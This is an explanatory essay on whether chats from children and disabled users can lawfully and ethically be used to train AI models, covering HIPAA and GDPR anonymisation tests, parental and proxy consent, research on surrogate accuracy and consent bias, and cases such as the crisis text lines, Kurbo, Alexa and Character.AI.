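HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, applies to healthcare providers, health insurers and companies that handle records for them. It doesn't cover the consumer chatbot Ellie used, so suppose she lived in Ohio and had typed the same message into her hospital's chatbot. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the US health department's Office for Civil Rights, describes two ways the hospital could de-identify the chat so that HIPAA no longer applies to it.

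Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, places smaller than a state, dates more precise than a year, IP addresses and voice prints. It would remove Ellie's name but could keep her Crohn's diagnosis. It could also keep her age, because the list only covers ages over 89. Mrs Okafor's name might stay too, because she is a teacher and the hospital only has to remove the names of patients and of their relatives, employers and household members.

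The last item on the list covers any other unique characteristic, such as being the current president of the state university. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining text could identify the patient, which the office defines as clear and direct knowledge. It gives the example of a hospital that knows a researcher on its staff could recognise a relative from a complicated series of operations. By the same logic, the hospital would have to remove the mention of the lighthouse keeper if it knew that a grader's son was in the play, but could probably keep it if it knew nothing about the play or the graders.

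Knowing about re-identification research doesn't count as actual knowledge under Safe Harbor. The office wanted the rule to be simple, so it doesn't expect a hospital to assume that every recipient can do what researchers have done. This position was easier to defend in 2012, when re-identification usually took a specialist, than it is now that Li's AI agent can attempt it for less than 50 cents.

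The hospital can instead ask a statistical expert to judge the risk. The expert must determine that the chance of an anticipated recipient identifying the patient with reasonably available information is "very small", and must document the analysis. The rule doesn't define "very small" numerically. This method suits Ellie's chat better, because the expert considers who will read it. A lab in another state would have little chance of finding her, but a public dataset could reach her classmates, so the expert would probably insist on removing the play.

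The office acknowledges that either method leaves some risk. Even so, HIPAA no longer restricts the data, so the hospital could give the chat to an AI developer for training.

### The European test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no such list. It treats data about a person as anonymous only if nobody could identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used. Britain, where Ellie actually lives, uses much the same test.

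The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains the test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, on which consultation closed on 30 October 2026. The board says a person can be identified without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. For example, on a street where several people wear black suits and several are walking dogs, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" may identify exactly one person.

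For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero. A developer can disregard methods of identification that are impossible or take disproportionate effort. It can also disregard illegal methods, unless there is evidence that someone is likely to break the law. A contract that forbids re-identification counts for less than a legal ban, because the parties can change or ignore it. The board also warns developers not to rely on a lack of motive. Its list of people who might identify someone includes friends, neighbours and rogue employees, whereas the re-identification experiments mostly tested what strangers could do with search tools.

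Whether the masked chat is personal data depends on who has it. A company that still has the original can look Ellie up, so for that company the masked version is personal data. It is also personal data for a contractor who grades chats on the company's instructions, even one who lives abroad and could never find her. The board judges such a contractor by what the company can do, since companies could otherwise avoid the law by outsourcing. The board assesses a recipient separately only if it decides for itself how to use the chat, such as an independent research institute.

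No regulator has ruled on a chat like Ellie's, but the tests would probably give these results:

| Who gets the masked chat | Safe Harbor | Expert's judgement | Draft EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent lab in another country | Passes | Passes | May be anonymous for the lab |
| A contractor working for whoever has the original | Passes | Passes | Personal data |
| A contractor whose son is in the play | Fails if the hospital knows | Fails if the expert knows | Personal data |
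| Anyone, through a public dataset | Passes | Fails | Personal data |

The European test is also stricter about whole datasets. If a developer masks 50,000 chats and someone could trace only Ellie's, the developer must treat all 50,000 as personal data unless it handles hers separately. The risk of re-identification has to be insignificant for every patient, so a low average rate, like the 0.34% in the experiment on New York hospital notes, isn't enough.

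The board adds that companies shouldn't call data "de-identified" if people in it can still be identified. Anthropic and OpenAI both use that word for chats they keep.

Search histories are the closest thing to chat logs that the board has assessed. The European Commission is working out how Google's parent company, Alphabet, must share people's searches with rival search engines after anonymising the people who typed them. The board's chair, Talus (2026), sent the Commission comments warning that the proposed measures might not be sufficient in other circumstances, so an AI company can't assume that they would anonymise its chats. The comments also point out that people mentioned in a search keep their rights, as Mrs Okafor would in Ellie's chat.

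### EDPS v SRB and the proposed new definition

This recipient-by-recipient approach follows *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the agency could link to names. Several people complained that the agency hadn't told them it would share data with Deloitte.

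The court held that pseudonymised data isn't automatically personal data for every recipient, as IAPP's *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* explains. But the court rejected the agency's argument that it therefore didn't have to mention Deloitte. The duty to disclose who will receive people's data applies when the data is collected, and the agency knew then whose data it was. Similarly, an AI company that shares chats with outside researchers would have to tell Ellie's family, even if the researchers could never identify her.

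In November 2025 the Commission proposed writing a similar principle into the GDPR. Information wouldn't be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, according to LexBlog's *EDPB guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

The argument is partly about what happens when data is passed on. Suppose a lab that can't identify Ellie is likely to pass her chat to a company in her town that can. Critics of a narrow definition say the lab already has personal data, because the court said impersonal data can become personal once someone makes it available to a recipient who can identify the person. An article in the National Law Review argues that this misreads the court's reasoning. Under the board's draft, the lab already has personal data if the transfer is reasonably likely.

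The EU's member states rejected the new definition. Their negotiating position, agreed in October 2026, keeps the current one and adds standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament should agree its own position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Its members have proposed over 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and the related rules on online privacy, by noyb's count in *Ranking* (2026). The existing definition applies until the two sides agree.

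### Can a trained model be anonymous?

Even if a developer deletes Ellie's chat after training, the model might still contain personal data about her. Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how to decide whether a model does. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights even though the weights look nothing like the original text.

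A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data directly from it or obtain personal data by asking it questions, even by accident. This must be true for every person in the training data, so a low average risk isn't enough.

Regulators decide case by case whether a model counts as anonymous. They look at how the developer chose and filtered the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how the model performed in tests. These tests include the extraction, membership and attribute attacks described earlier. The board warns that passing them is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. It also expects more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

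The Yale hospital model would be very unlikely to pass the test for anonymity if the public had access to it, because it reproduced names from its training records. The case for VaultGemma is much stronger, although a regulator would still want to know how it performed against attacks other than extraction. HIPAA's guidance was written for records and has no comparable test for models.

The answer also affects what happens after unlawful training. Suppose a developer trained a model on Ellie's chat without a legal ground. If the model still contains her data, the regulator has to consider whether the developer can lawfully keep using it, and another company that adopts the model should check how it was trained. But if the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the original breach doesn't make its later use unlawful. The regulator can still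 penalise the training, so Ellie's mother could win her complaint while the model stays in use.

### When a company has to ask a parent

In the US, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to services whose operators know they are collecting a child's data. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) lists ways for such a service to obtain a parent's verifiable consent, including a signed form, a payment card check, a video call and a government ID. Parents can later review the data, have it deleted or refuse further collection.

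The Federal Trade Commission amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company now needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The commission said that disclosing data to train or develop AI isn't integral. A parent can therefore let a child use a homework app but refuse to let the company share the child's questions with an AI developer.

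The separate consent covers disclosure to others. If the chatbot's own developer trains on the chats, it needs a parent's consent to collect and use them, but the amendment doesn't clearly require separate consent for training. The amended rule does prohibit keeping children's data indefinitely and requires a written retention policy.

These rules don't help if the company doesn't know the user is a child, as when Ellie uses her mother's account. If a reviewer reads that she is in Year 7, the company might then know enough to trigger the rule, but it probably wouldn't if an automated system processed the conversation and never flagged her age.

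European law sets a higher age in some countries. The GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for online services offered directly to children under 16, but countries can lower this age to 13. Britain chose 13, so Ellie could agree for herself next year, whereas in Germany she would have to wait until she was 16. Canada's federal privacy law has no fixed age. Addae and colleagues explain that consent there depends on whether the child can understand what she is agreeing to. This can allow a mature 12-year-old to consent for herself, but a chatbot would find it hard to judge whether she understands.

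The European age limits apply only when a company relies on consent. If it claims a legitimate interest instead, it doesn't have to ask a parent. The board's 2024 opinion sets out three conditions for this. The interest must be lawful, specific and real, and the board gives developing a chatbot as an example. There must be no less intrusive way to pursue the interest, which is doubtful for Ellie's chat if volunteers could supply similar conversations. Finally, the user's interests must not outweigh the company's, and the GDPR gives particular weight to a child's interests. Users also have a right to object.

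Ellie's illness makes this harder for the company because the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. The opinion cites a court ruling that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Bulk chat logs almost certainly contain such items.

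This may change before the definition of personal data does. Rudl reports that the member states want to confirm that companies can train AI on personal data under legitimate interest. They also support an exception for sensitive data in AI development, with added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). If Parliament agrees, a European developer might be able to train on chats like Ellie's without anyone's consent.

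### Permission and assent in research

Research on children usually requires a parent's permission and the child's assent. The US rules for federally funded studies require assent if an ethics committee considers the child capable of it, given her age, maturity and state of mind. Under these rules, one parent's permission can be enough if the research poses no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people encounter in daily life or in routine examinations.

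If the risk is slightly higher and the child won't benefit, the study must be likely to produce important knowledge about the child's own condition, and both parents must normally agree. A researcher could ask Ellie to accept a little extra risk in a study of Crohn's disease, but not in one unrelated to her condition.

The rules define assent as a child's affirmative agreement, not "mere failure to object". By that standard, a child hasn't assented to training just because the setting is on by default. OpenAI's parental controls also let a parent leave training on against a teenager's wishes, whereas a researcher would normally have to accept the teenager's refusal.

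These rules generally don't bind a company that trains on its own users' chats without federal funding. Even a funded researcher may fall outside them if the people in the chats can't be readily identified from what the researcher receives. The rules are a standard for comparison that most AI companies have no legal duty to meet.

### Supported decisions

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to provide the support they need to use it. In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the convention's expert committee called on governments to replace systems in which someone else decides for disabled people with systems that help them decide for themselves.

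Someone with an intellectual disability might not understand "we may use your content to improve our models", but might understand if a supporter showed them one of their own chats and said, "People at the company might read this, and the computer might learn from it. Is that all right?" A company could write its consent setting that way for everyone.

If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee wants supporters to make the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of deciding what would be good for them. For example, if a woman who can't speak turns her tablet face down whenever a stranger comes in, her supporter might reasonably take this to mean that she wouldn't want strangers reading her messages, even if the chance of harm is tiny.

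Not every government accepts the committee's position. When Canada ratified the convention, it declared that it understood Article 12 to permit substitute decisions in appropriate circumstances. Such decisions are easiest to justify when someone can't express any preference, or is in a crisis and insists on something they would normally reject. For the man who has psychotic episodes, a company could often avoid needing a substitute decision by asking him in March what it may do with anything he types in April. It could also leave the April chats out of training until he is well enough to decide.

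England's Mental Capacity Act combines the two approaches. Nobody may treat an adult as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help the adult decide. If the person still can't, others decide in the person's best interests and must consider the person's wishes, feelings and values.

### Can a proxy agree to training?

A proxy can choose what is in the person's best interests or what the person would have chosen, which lawyers call substituted judgement. A woman whose husband can no longer make decisions after a stroke may know that he signed up for every medical study he could but refused to give shops his email address. Ellie has never made such choices as an adult, so her mother would have to guess what she might want as one. Parents therefore usually go by best interests. Experiments can measure how accurately proxies guess.

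Training on chats fits neither standard well, partly because Ellie gets almost nothing from the use of her own chat. Any improvement mostly helps people who later ask similar questions, and the company may profit from it. If Ellie bears even a slight risk for no benefit, a strict best-interests test would require her mother to always refuse.

The use is also open-ended. Her mother might be happy for the chat to help a chatbot explain infusions to children but object to its use to improve a companion character or an advertising tool. The board expects developers in Europe to give some detail about the type of model and what it will do, but a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" doesn't distinguish between these uses, which makes it hard to work out what someone would have chosen.

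And Ellie can't fully reverse the decision when she turns 18, because by then it will probably be too late to remove her chat's influence from models already trained. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she can exercise them herself. The right to decide who knows about her illness could be one of these.

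Medical ethicists had much the same argument in the 1970s. Paul Ramsey, in *The Patient as Person* (1970), held that parents may not volunteer a child for research that doesn't benefit the child, however small the risk, because nobody can be charitable on someone else's behalf. Richard McCormick replied in *Proxy Consent in the Experimentation Situation* (1974) that parents may agree to low-risk research, because the child ought to agree and therefore would if she could. Ramsey objected that this assigns an adult's moral duties to a child.

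The research rules ended up closer to McCormick's position. Proxies now routinely agree to low-risk studies that benefit a group, and without such studies doctors would know much less about treating children or people with dementia. If a mother can let researchers use her daughter's leftover blood sample to study Crohn's disease, it seems odd that she could never let a developer use one of her daughter's masked chats to improve its model's answers about the disease.

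But research comes with conditions that ordinary chat training lacks. If research won't benefit a participant who can't consent, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, allows it only if it aims to help the group that person belongs to, researchers couldn't do it with people who can consent, and the risk and burden are minimal. For adults who can't decide, the Mental Capacity Act adds that such research must not significantly interfere with their privacy. A default setting that collects everything for every purpose doesn't meet these conditions, but a developer could meet them by asking families for chats about one illness, using those chats only to improve answers about it, and letting an independent committee check the plan.

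The argument about withdrawal also has a partial answer. Someone who leaves a medical study can't remove their result from an average already published, and few people think this makes the study wrong. Ellie's position is much like theirs if the model meets the board's test of anonymity, which depends on whether anyone could learn something about her from it. But if the model can still link the lighthouse keeper to Crohn's disease, she has lost privacy that withdrawing can't restore.

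Another reply is that refusing consent is also a decision made for someone else, so it needs justification too. If every parent of a child with Crohn's disease refuses, chatbots may go on answering these children badly, and no child will have been asked about that either.

Still, refusing is easier to undo than agreeing. If Ellie's mother refuses, Ellie can offer her chats when she is older, and the model loses one example among what may be thousands. If her mother agrees, some of the consequences may be permanent. This favours refusing in doubtful cases, at least for a common illness. When the illness is very rare, a refusal is a greater loss to the other children, but taking part also exposes the child more.

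## Studies of how people and their proxies decide

Ellie's mother may make a different choice about training than Ellie would have made. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in hospitals. They ask patients what treatment they would want in an imagined situation, and separately ask a relative to predict the patient's answer.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how well proxies predict patients' treatment choices, with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them. Nearly all the scenarios were about saving or prolonging life, so proxies may be more or less accurate on decisions about data.

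Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found that the accuracy of proxies' predictions ranged from 33% to 100% across studies, with a median of 71%. The 100% came from an experiment with only 14 pairs, in which all the relatives who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with 33% of those who only heard a description. In some of the studies reviewed, talking to the patient beforehand did help. But according to *I Wish I Knew*, such talks may only make proxies less likely to say they don't know.

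### How much agreement is luck

If 95% of patients would accept a treatment and 95% of proxies accept it for them, the two will agree about 90% of the time even if researchers pair them at random. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

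A proxy should also do better than a stranger who gives every patient the most common answer. Data from a 2013 paper by Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, allow this comparison. They asked 200 emergency patients to imagine having a stroke and make a set of choices, then gave the same choices to a relative or friend who might decide for them. The fourth column is calculated from their published counts.

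| Choice offered | Patients who said yes | Proxies who agreed with the patient | Accuracy of always giving the most common answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug instead of no treatment | 97.5% | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Clot-removal procedure instead of the drug | 9.5% | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Ordinary trial of a new treatment | 21.5% | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Trial that shifts patients to the better treatment | 58% | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

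The stranger would have done better than the proxies every time. Bryant and colleagues argue that kappa is too harsh when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and they prefer another measure, which gives 0.96 for the first choice. Their criticism of kappa is fair, but it doesn't show that the proxies knew anything about the individual patient. On the last choice, the proxies agreed with 49% of patients but rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average.

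The researchers knew the most common answer here only because they had asked the patients. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz et al., 2007) tested a rule based on earlier research. The rule assumes that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and the proxies were right in 78.4%.

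Such rules give the wrong answer for everyone who differs from the majority. In Bryant and colleagues' study, 43 patients wanted to join the ordinary trial. A rule of always refusing would have kept out all 43, while their proxies said yes for nine of them. A rule for chatbot training would have the same fault, and someone would first have to find out what most children with Crohn's disease want.

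Proxies don't always err in the same direction, which makes their mistakes harder to allow for. In Bryant and colleagues' study, proxies more often refused the ordinary trial when the patient wanted it than accepted it when the patient did not. Pfeilsticker, Siqueri and colleagues (2020), in *Intensive care unit patients' opinion on enrollment in clinical research*, found the opposite in São Paulo. Of 208 intensive care patients, 74% would volunteer for research, while 87% of their representatives would authorise it. Agreement between patients and representatives was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.11).

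That study also covered research that uses only medical records, which is closer to training on chats. Among patients already willing to join research, 93% would take part in a records study, compared with 64% for a trial of a new drug. Most of the patients were in a private hospital, and nobody asked them about a company using their records to build a product.

Proxies may also be answering for themselves. *Research Advance Directives* cites a study in which 62.5% of proxies' judgements reflected their own wishes rather than the patient's.

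Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, surveyed 503 Americans aged 50 or over about joining dementia research if they could no longer decide. Depending on the research described to them, 57% to 71% would give a relative at least some freedom to go against their stated preference. This is a good reason to trust a proxy an adult has authorised, but Ellie has never given her mother that freedom.

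### Parents and teenagers

In *Adolescent and Parent Perspectives on Digital Phenotyping in Youths With Chronic Pain* (2024), Nestor, Chimoff and colleagues asked teenagers at a US pain clinic and their parents whether researchers could use nine kinds of data from the teenagers' phones. Of these, keyboard and microphone data are probably the closest to a chat log.

In 31 of 82 families, the parent and teenager disagreed about sharing keyboard data. In 22 of those 31 (27% of all the families), the parent would have shared it and the teenager refused, so relying on the parent's consent alone would have overridden the teenager. Yet parents and teenagers as groups did not differ significantly in their support for research use. A survey that reports only the two groups' averages can therefore miss most of the conflict within families.

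Only 27% of the teenagers would share keyboard, microphone or messaging data with their parents. A mother who reads her daughter's chats before deciding whether to allow training on them may make a better-informed choice, but her daughter may mind the reading more than the training. *Late adolescents’ own and assumed parental preferences towards health-care related confidentiality* describes a similar conflict in Belgium. The young people wanted a doctor to keep a sexually transmitted disease confidential, but believed their parents would want to know.

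Parents and other caregivers are sometimes more willing than young people to share health data, and sometimes less. Deeney, Sonig and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Sensitivity of Sensor-Based Digital Health Data*, interviewed 20 adolescents and 20 caregivers about devices that track signals such as voice, facial expression and location. Eighteen caregivers and nine adolescents were reluctant to share the data beyond the clinical team. Burdge, Burn and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions, attitudes, and concerns of underrepresented groups*, reviewed 17 studies on the use of young people's health data. In one study, 89% of caregivers and 73% of young people would share health information for non-profit research. In another, young people were less likely than parents to refuse to donate DNA.

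Nearly all of these answers are hypothetical, and people can respond differently to a real request. In one Italian study that Burdge and colleagues reviewed, 97% of parents of children with neurological conditions said they would donate their child's data to a biobank, but the study had only 30 parents. When a German household survey actually asked for genetic samples, 58% of those interviewed agreed, but only 26% of eligible children took part, according to *Cohort profile*. The two groups of families also differed, since most of the German children presumably weren't ill.

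*Sharing longitudinal, non-biological birth cohort data* describes interviews with 55 people aged 17 to 19, whose views on whether researchers needed consent also changed as the interviewers presented new scenarios. A single yes or no would record such views poorly. The parents in *Parent attitudes towards data sharing in developmental science* preferred dynamic consent, which people can revise over time, or tiered consent, which lets them choose between uses. They were less comfortable with one broad permission, such as OpenAI's training setting. Parents of children with neurodevelopmental conditions didn't differ significantly from other parents.

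### What users know about training

Ellie can't meaningfully assent to training unless she knows that a company stores what she types and may use it to change the model. Researchers have mostly studied other aspects of children's understanding, such as whether they think a chatbot has feelings.

The review *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) reports that older children can recognise disclaimers about a chatbot's limits, but the youngest don't. However, *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025) notes that older children don't always understand better how AI works. According to *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (2025), children aged 6 to 12 may see chatbots as friends or trusted adults, which encourages them to disclose personal information.

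*Ask Me Anything* (2025) comes closer to the question of training. The researchers asked children how a chatbot answered their questions, and one possible answer was that it is a "smart computer program that learns from questions and answers". They took this choice as a possible sign that a child understood the basics of machine learning. But Ellie could choose that answer without realising that the program might learn from her message about the infusion, or that a stranger might read it first.

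The adults who would decide for children often don't know about training either. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. Most didn't know that companies can train models on their chats, or that they could opt out. The survey ran in mid-2024, so awareness may have grown since.

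People can also misjudge a setting after reading about it. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 US adults who already used chatbots for emotional or social support to read descriptions of privacy controls and say how each would affect their use of a chatbot. Being able to delete chats had the largest positive effect, ahead of being able to opt out of training, which people found hard to understand. Many also doubted that the controls would work as promised.

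Deleting a conversation doesn't affect models already trained on it, so someone who writes freely and plans to delete everything later may be less protected than someone who opts out before typing.

These users seem to care about privacy. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents called chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, and rated it more sensitive than the contents of emails. Their concern depended partly on whether they had consented and whether the company had removed identifying details. Their silence about a default setting is therefore weak evidence that they agree with it.

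### Disabled people's reasons and fears

Disabled people have reasons both to share their data and to withhold it. A record of shaky movements helps a computer adjust its pointer, but it could also reveal an illness to an employer. Hamidi and colleagues (2018), in *Who Should Have Access to my Pointing Data?*, interviewed older adults who had difficulty using a mouse or similar device. The interviewees were positive about assistive technology that collects personal data to adapt to them, but had strong preferences about who could see the data and what those people could do with it.

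Park and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Online Infrastructure for Collecting AI Data From People With Disabilities*, asked disabled people about their motives and concerns and also had people upload sample files through a trial website, so the study did not rely only on hypothetical questions. The Speech Accessibility Project's contributors are stronger evidence that many disabled people will share data when someone asks them directly and explains the purpose.

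Some of the adolescents in Deeney and colleagues' interviews were autistic or had conditions such as anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. One was "all for" sharing data that could help researchers help others. Another said, "It's my information, keep it that way." Caregivers worried that insurers might use the data to set prices, or that future employers or colleges might get it.

Most interviewees had moderate or high trust in existing protections, but many overestimated them, and some assumed that HIPAA would apply. People who agree to share data because they wrongly believe a law protects it haven't made an informed choice.

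Families in the studies that Burdge and colleagues reviewed cared about what the research was for. Compared with other parents, those whose children had autism or fragile X syndrome, a genetic condition that often causes intellectual disability, more strongly preferred studies on topics that mattered to them personally and cared more about getting results back. Young people in several studies worried that someone could re-identify them from anonymised data, especially if they belonged to a small or distinctive group. The experiments on masked chats suggest that this worry is reasonable.

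### Who is missing when people choose

Consent bias can arise even when a developer asks everyone properly. The best evidence comes from medical records, because researchers can sometimes compare people who consented with those who did not.

de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies in which researchers sought permission to reuse health records. Only one compared the two procedures directly. Its researchers wrote to 1,129 Australian mothers about linking their babies' vaccination and hospital records, and randomly assigned each mother to opt in or opt out. With opt-in, 21% of the babies' records became available. With opt-out, 96% did.

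Hardly any of that gap comes from mothers who objected. About 21% replied to say yes when they had to opt in, and about 4% replied to say no when they had to opt out. Because mothers were assigned to the groups at random, roughly three-quarters would probably have said nothing either way, so whether they were included depended on the default.

When mothers had to opt in, those with a university education were about 3.4 times as likely to agree as those with the least schooling, and the highest earners were twice as likely as the lowest. With opt-out, the researchers found no significant difference by education or income.

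Across the opt-in studies, people agreed more often when asked in person or by phone (86%) than when asked by post (about 57%). Proxies agreed about as often (82%) as people deciding for themselves (85%), although most of the proxy answers came from a single telephone survey about vaccinations.

A high consent rate can still leave out the sickest people. In a New Zealand study of women with invasive breast cancer, 90% agreed to join a register. The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 3% of those who joined and 13% of those who didn't. The resulting error in an average is

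error = share of people missing × (value for those who joined − value for those missing)

This gives 10% × (3% − 13%), or an error of about 1 percentage point. The register would show that 3% of patients had cancer that had spread, when the true figure was 4%. About a third of the patients whose cancer had spread would therefore be missing from the register. Some of them may never have been offered the form.

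Other studies in the review found similar gaps. Among patients taking an epilepsy drug, those who also took antidepressants were more likely to be missing from the study. In Dutch secure care homes, the young people who agreed to take part were more likely to be white and had stayed longer in treatment. If a chatbot is trained only on the logs of people who agreed, its training data might therefore contain less from people who are depressed or who leave care early.

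Low participation doesn't always skew the data. The German children who gave genetic samples closely resembled the other children in the survey in age, sex, region and family background, even though only 26% took part. But those comparisons don't cover illness, which would matter most for a medical chatbot.

A developer could partly correct the bias by giving more weight to chats from groups that rarely agree to share them, but this assumes that within each group, those who agree resemble those who refuse. If a man in a psychotic episode refuses because he believes the company is watching him, extra weight on calmer patients' chats won't teach a model how to answer him.

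Opt-out would bring in more of the people who are otherwise missing from the data, but many of them wouldn't know they were taking part. Grosse and Ebert's survey suggests this is a problem for chatbots. The Australian mothers had at least received a letter, signed by a paediatrician, about one specific study.

None of the studies in de Man and colleagues' review covered chatbot logs, so it's unknown whether families like Ellie's opt out more often than others. A company could check whether opt-out rates differ by country or subscription type. But to find out whether sick children were missing from its training data, it would probably have to analyse chats that users had asked it not to train on.

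## Legal cases and incidents

Surveys mostly ask people about hypothetical uses of their data, but in several real cases organisations shared the data, kept it too long or offered it for sale. Many of the people concerned found out from journalists, regulators or a bankruptcy court.

### Two crisis text lines

Crisis Text Line is a US charity whose volunteers text with people in distress, many of them teenagers. In January 2022 Alexandra Levine reported in Politico that the charity had shared data from these conversations with Loris, a company it had founded and partly owned. Loris sold software that helped customer service staff write more sympathetic replies. The charity had removed names and other identifying details before sharing the data.

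The charity said that texters had consented, because its automatic first reply linked to about 50 paragraphs of terms that disclosed the sharing. Someone texting in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to read them, and anyone who read them and objected could refuse only by giving up the help.

Within days of the article, the charity stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete what it had. The charity said Loris hadn't accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. The researcher danah boyd, who sat on the charity's board, wrote that she had voted for the arrangement but wouldn't have if she had known what she had since learned.

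Nobody showed that Loris or anyone else had identified a texter. Critics objected mainly to a charity using desperate people's messages to improve a commercial product, and removing names didn't address that objection.

A similar dispute followed in Britain weeks later. Shout, a text line run by the charity Mental Health Innovations, had told users on its website that individual conversations "cannot and will not ever be shared". Shanti Das reported in the Observer that the charity had deleted this promise in 2021 and given outside researchers access to conversations, including some with children under 13. One project with Imperial College London used 10.8 million messages from 271,445 conversations. The researchers wanted to predict suicidal thoughts, and part of the work inferred texters' age, gender and disability from their messages.

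Mental Health Innovations replied that it had removed names and phone numbers, and that all users had agreed to terms allowing research that would benefit people like them. Its purpose was much easier to defend than selling customer service software, because better predictions could help volunteers reach the texters most at risk sooner. But the terms contradicted a plain promise on the same website, and a frightened 12-year-old is far more likely to have read the promise. The UK's privacy regulator said it was assessing the evidence. As with Loris, nobody reported that a researcher had identified a texter.

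### Kurbo and Alexa

The US government has gone further when companies mishandled children's data. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, owned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. Children recorded their food, exercise and weight, and the app also collected names, email addresses and birth dates.

In 2022, the Justice Department filed a complaint for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleging that Kurbo had collected this data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. For years, a child could sign up without a parent by claiming to be at least 13. According to the complaint, hundreds of users who did this later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, and Kurbo let them keep using the service. The government also alleged that Kurbo kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked the company to delete it.

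WW and Kurbo settled for $1.5 million. They also had to delete the data they had collected unlawfully and destroy any models or algorithms built with it. The public order didn't identify a particular model, so it's unclear how much they had to destroy. Because they settled, no court tested the allegations at trial. The case shows that a US regulator can demand the destruction of a model as well as the data used to build it.

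In 2023 the US government brought a case against Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon told parents that they could delete their children's recordings, but the government alleged that the company kept some transcripts after parents asked for deletion. Amazon also kept the recordings indefinitely by default.

The FTC argued that the recordings were valuable for training Alexa because children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults'. The experiments that trained Whisper on schoolchildren's speech support this. But the FTC objected that the recordings' usefulness for training didn't entitle Amazon to keep them forever. Amazon could have trained on recordings it had collected with parents' consent and kept for a reasonable time.

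Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain recordings and inactive child accounts, and not use data due for deletion to create or improve its products. The order didn't require Amazon to destroy models it had already trained, so it could keep any models trained on recordings that parents had asked it to delete, even after deleting the recordings.

### What Character.AI collected and promised

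Character.AI is a website and app where people create AI characters and talk to them. Former Google researchers founded its developer, Character Technologies, in 2021. In 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with the characters, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. By then, many teenagers had been confiding in the characters for years.

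The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for sale. State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in their states, count more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces the total to a lawsuit by Kentucky, which cites the company's own records. Because the total counts accounts, it may include some people twice. The figure for minors could be too low, because it omits children who gave a false age or used a parent's account, as Ellie did with her chatbot.

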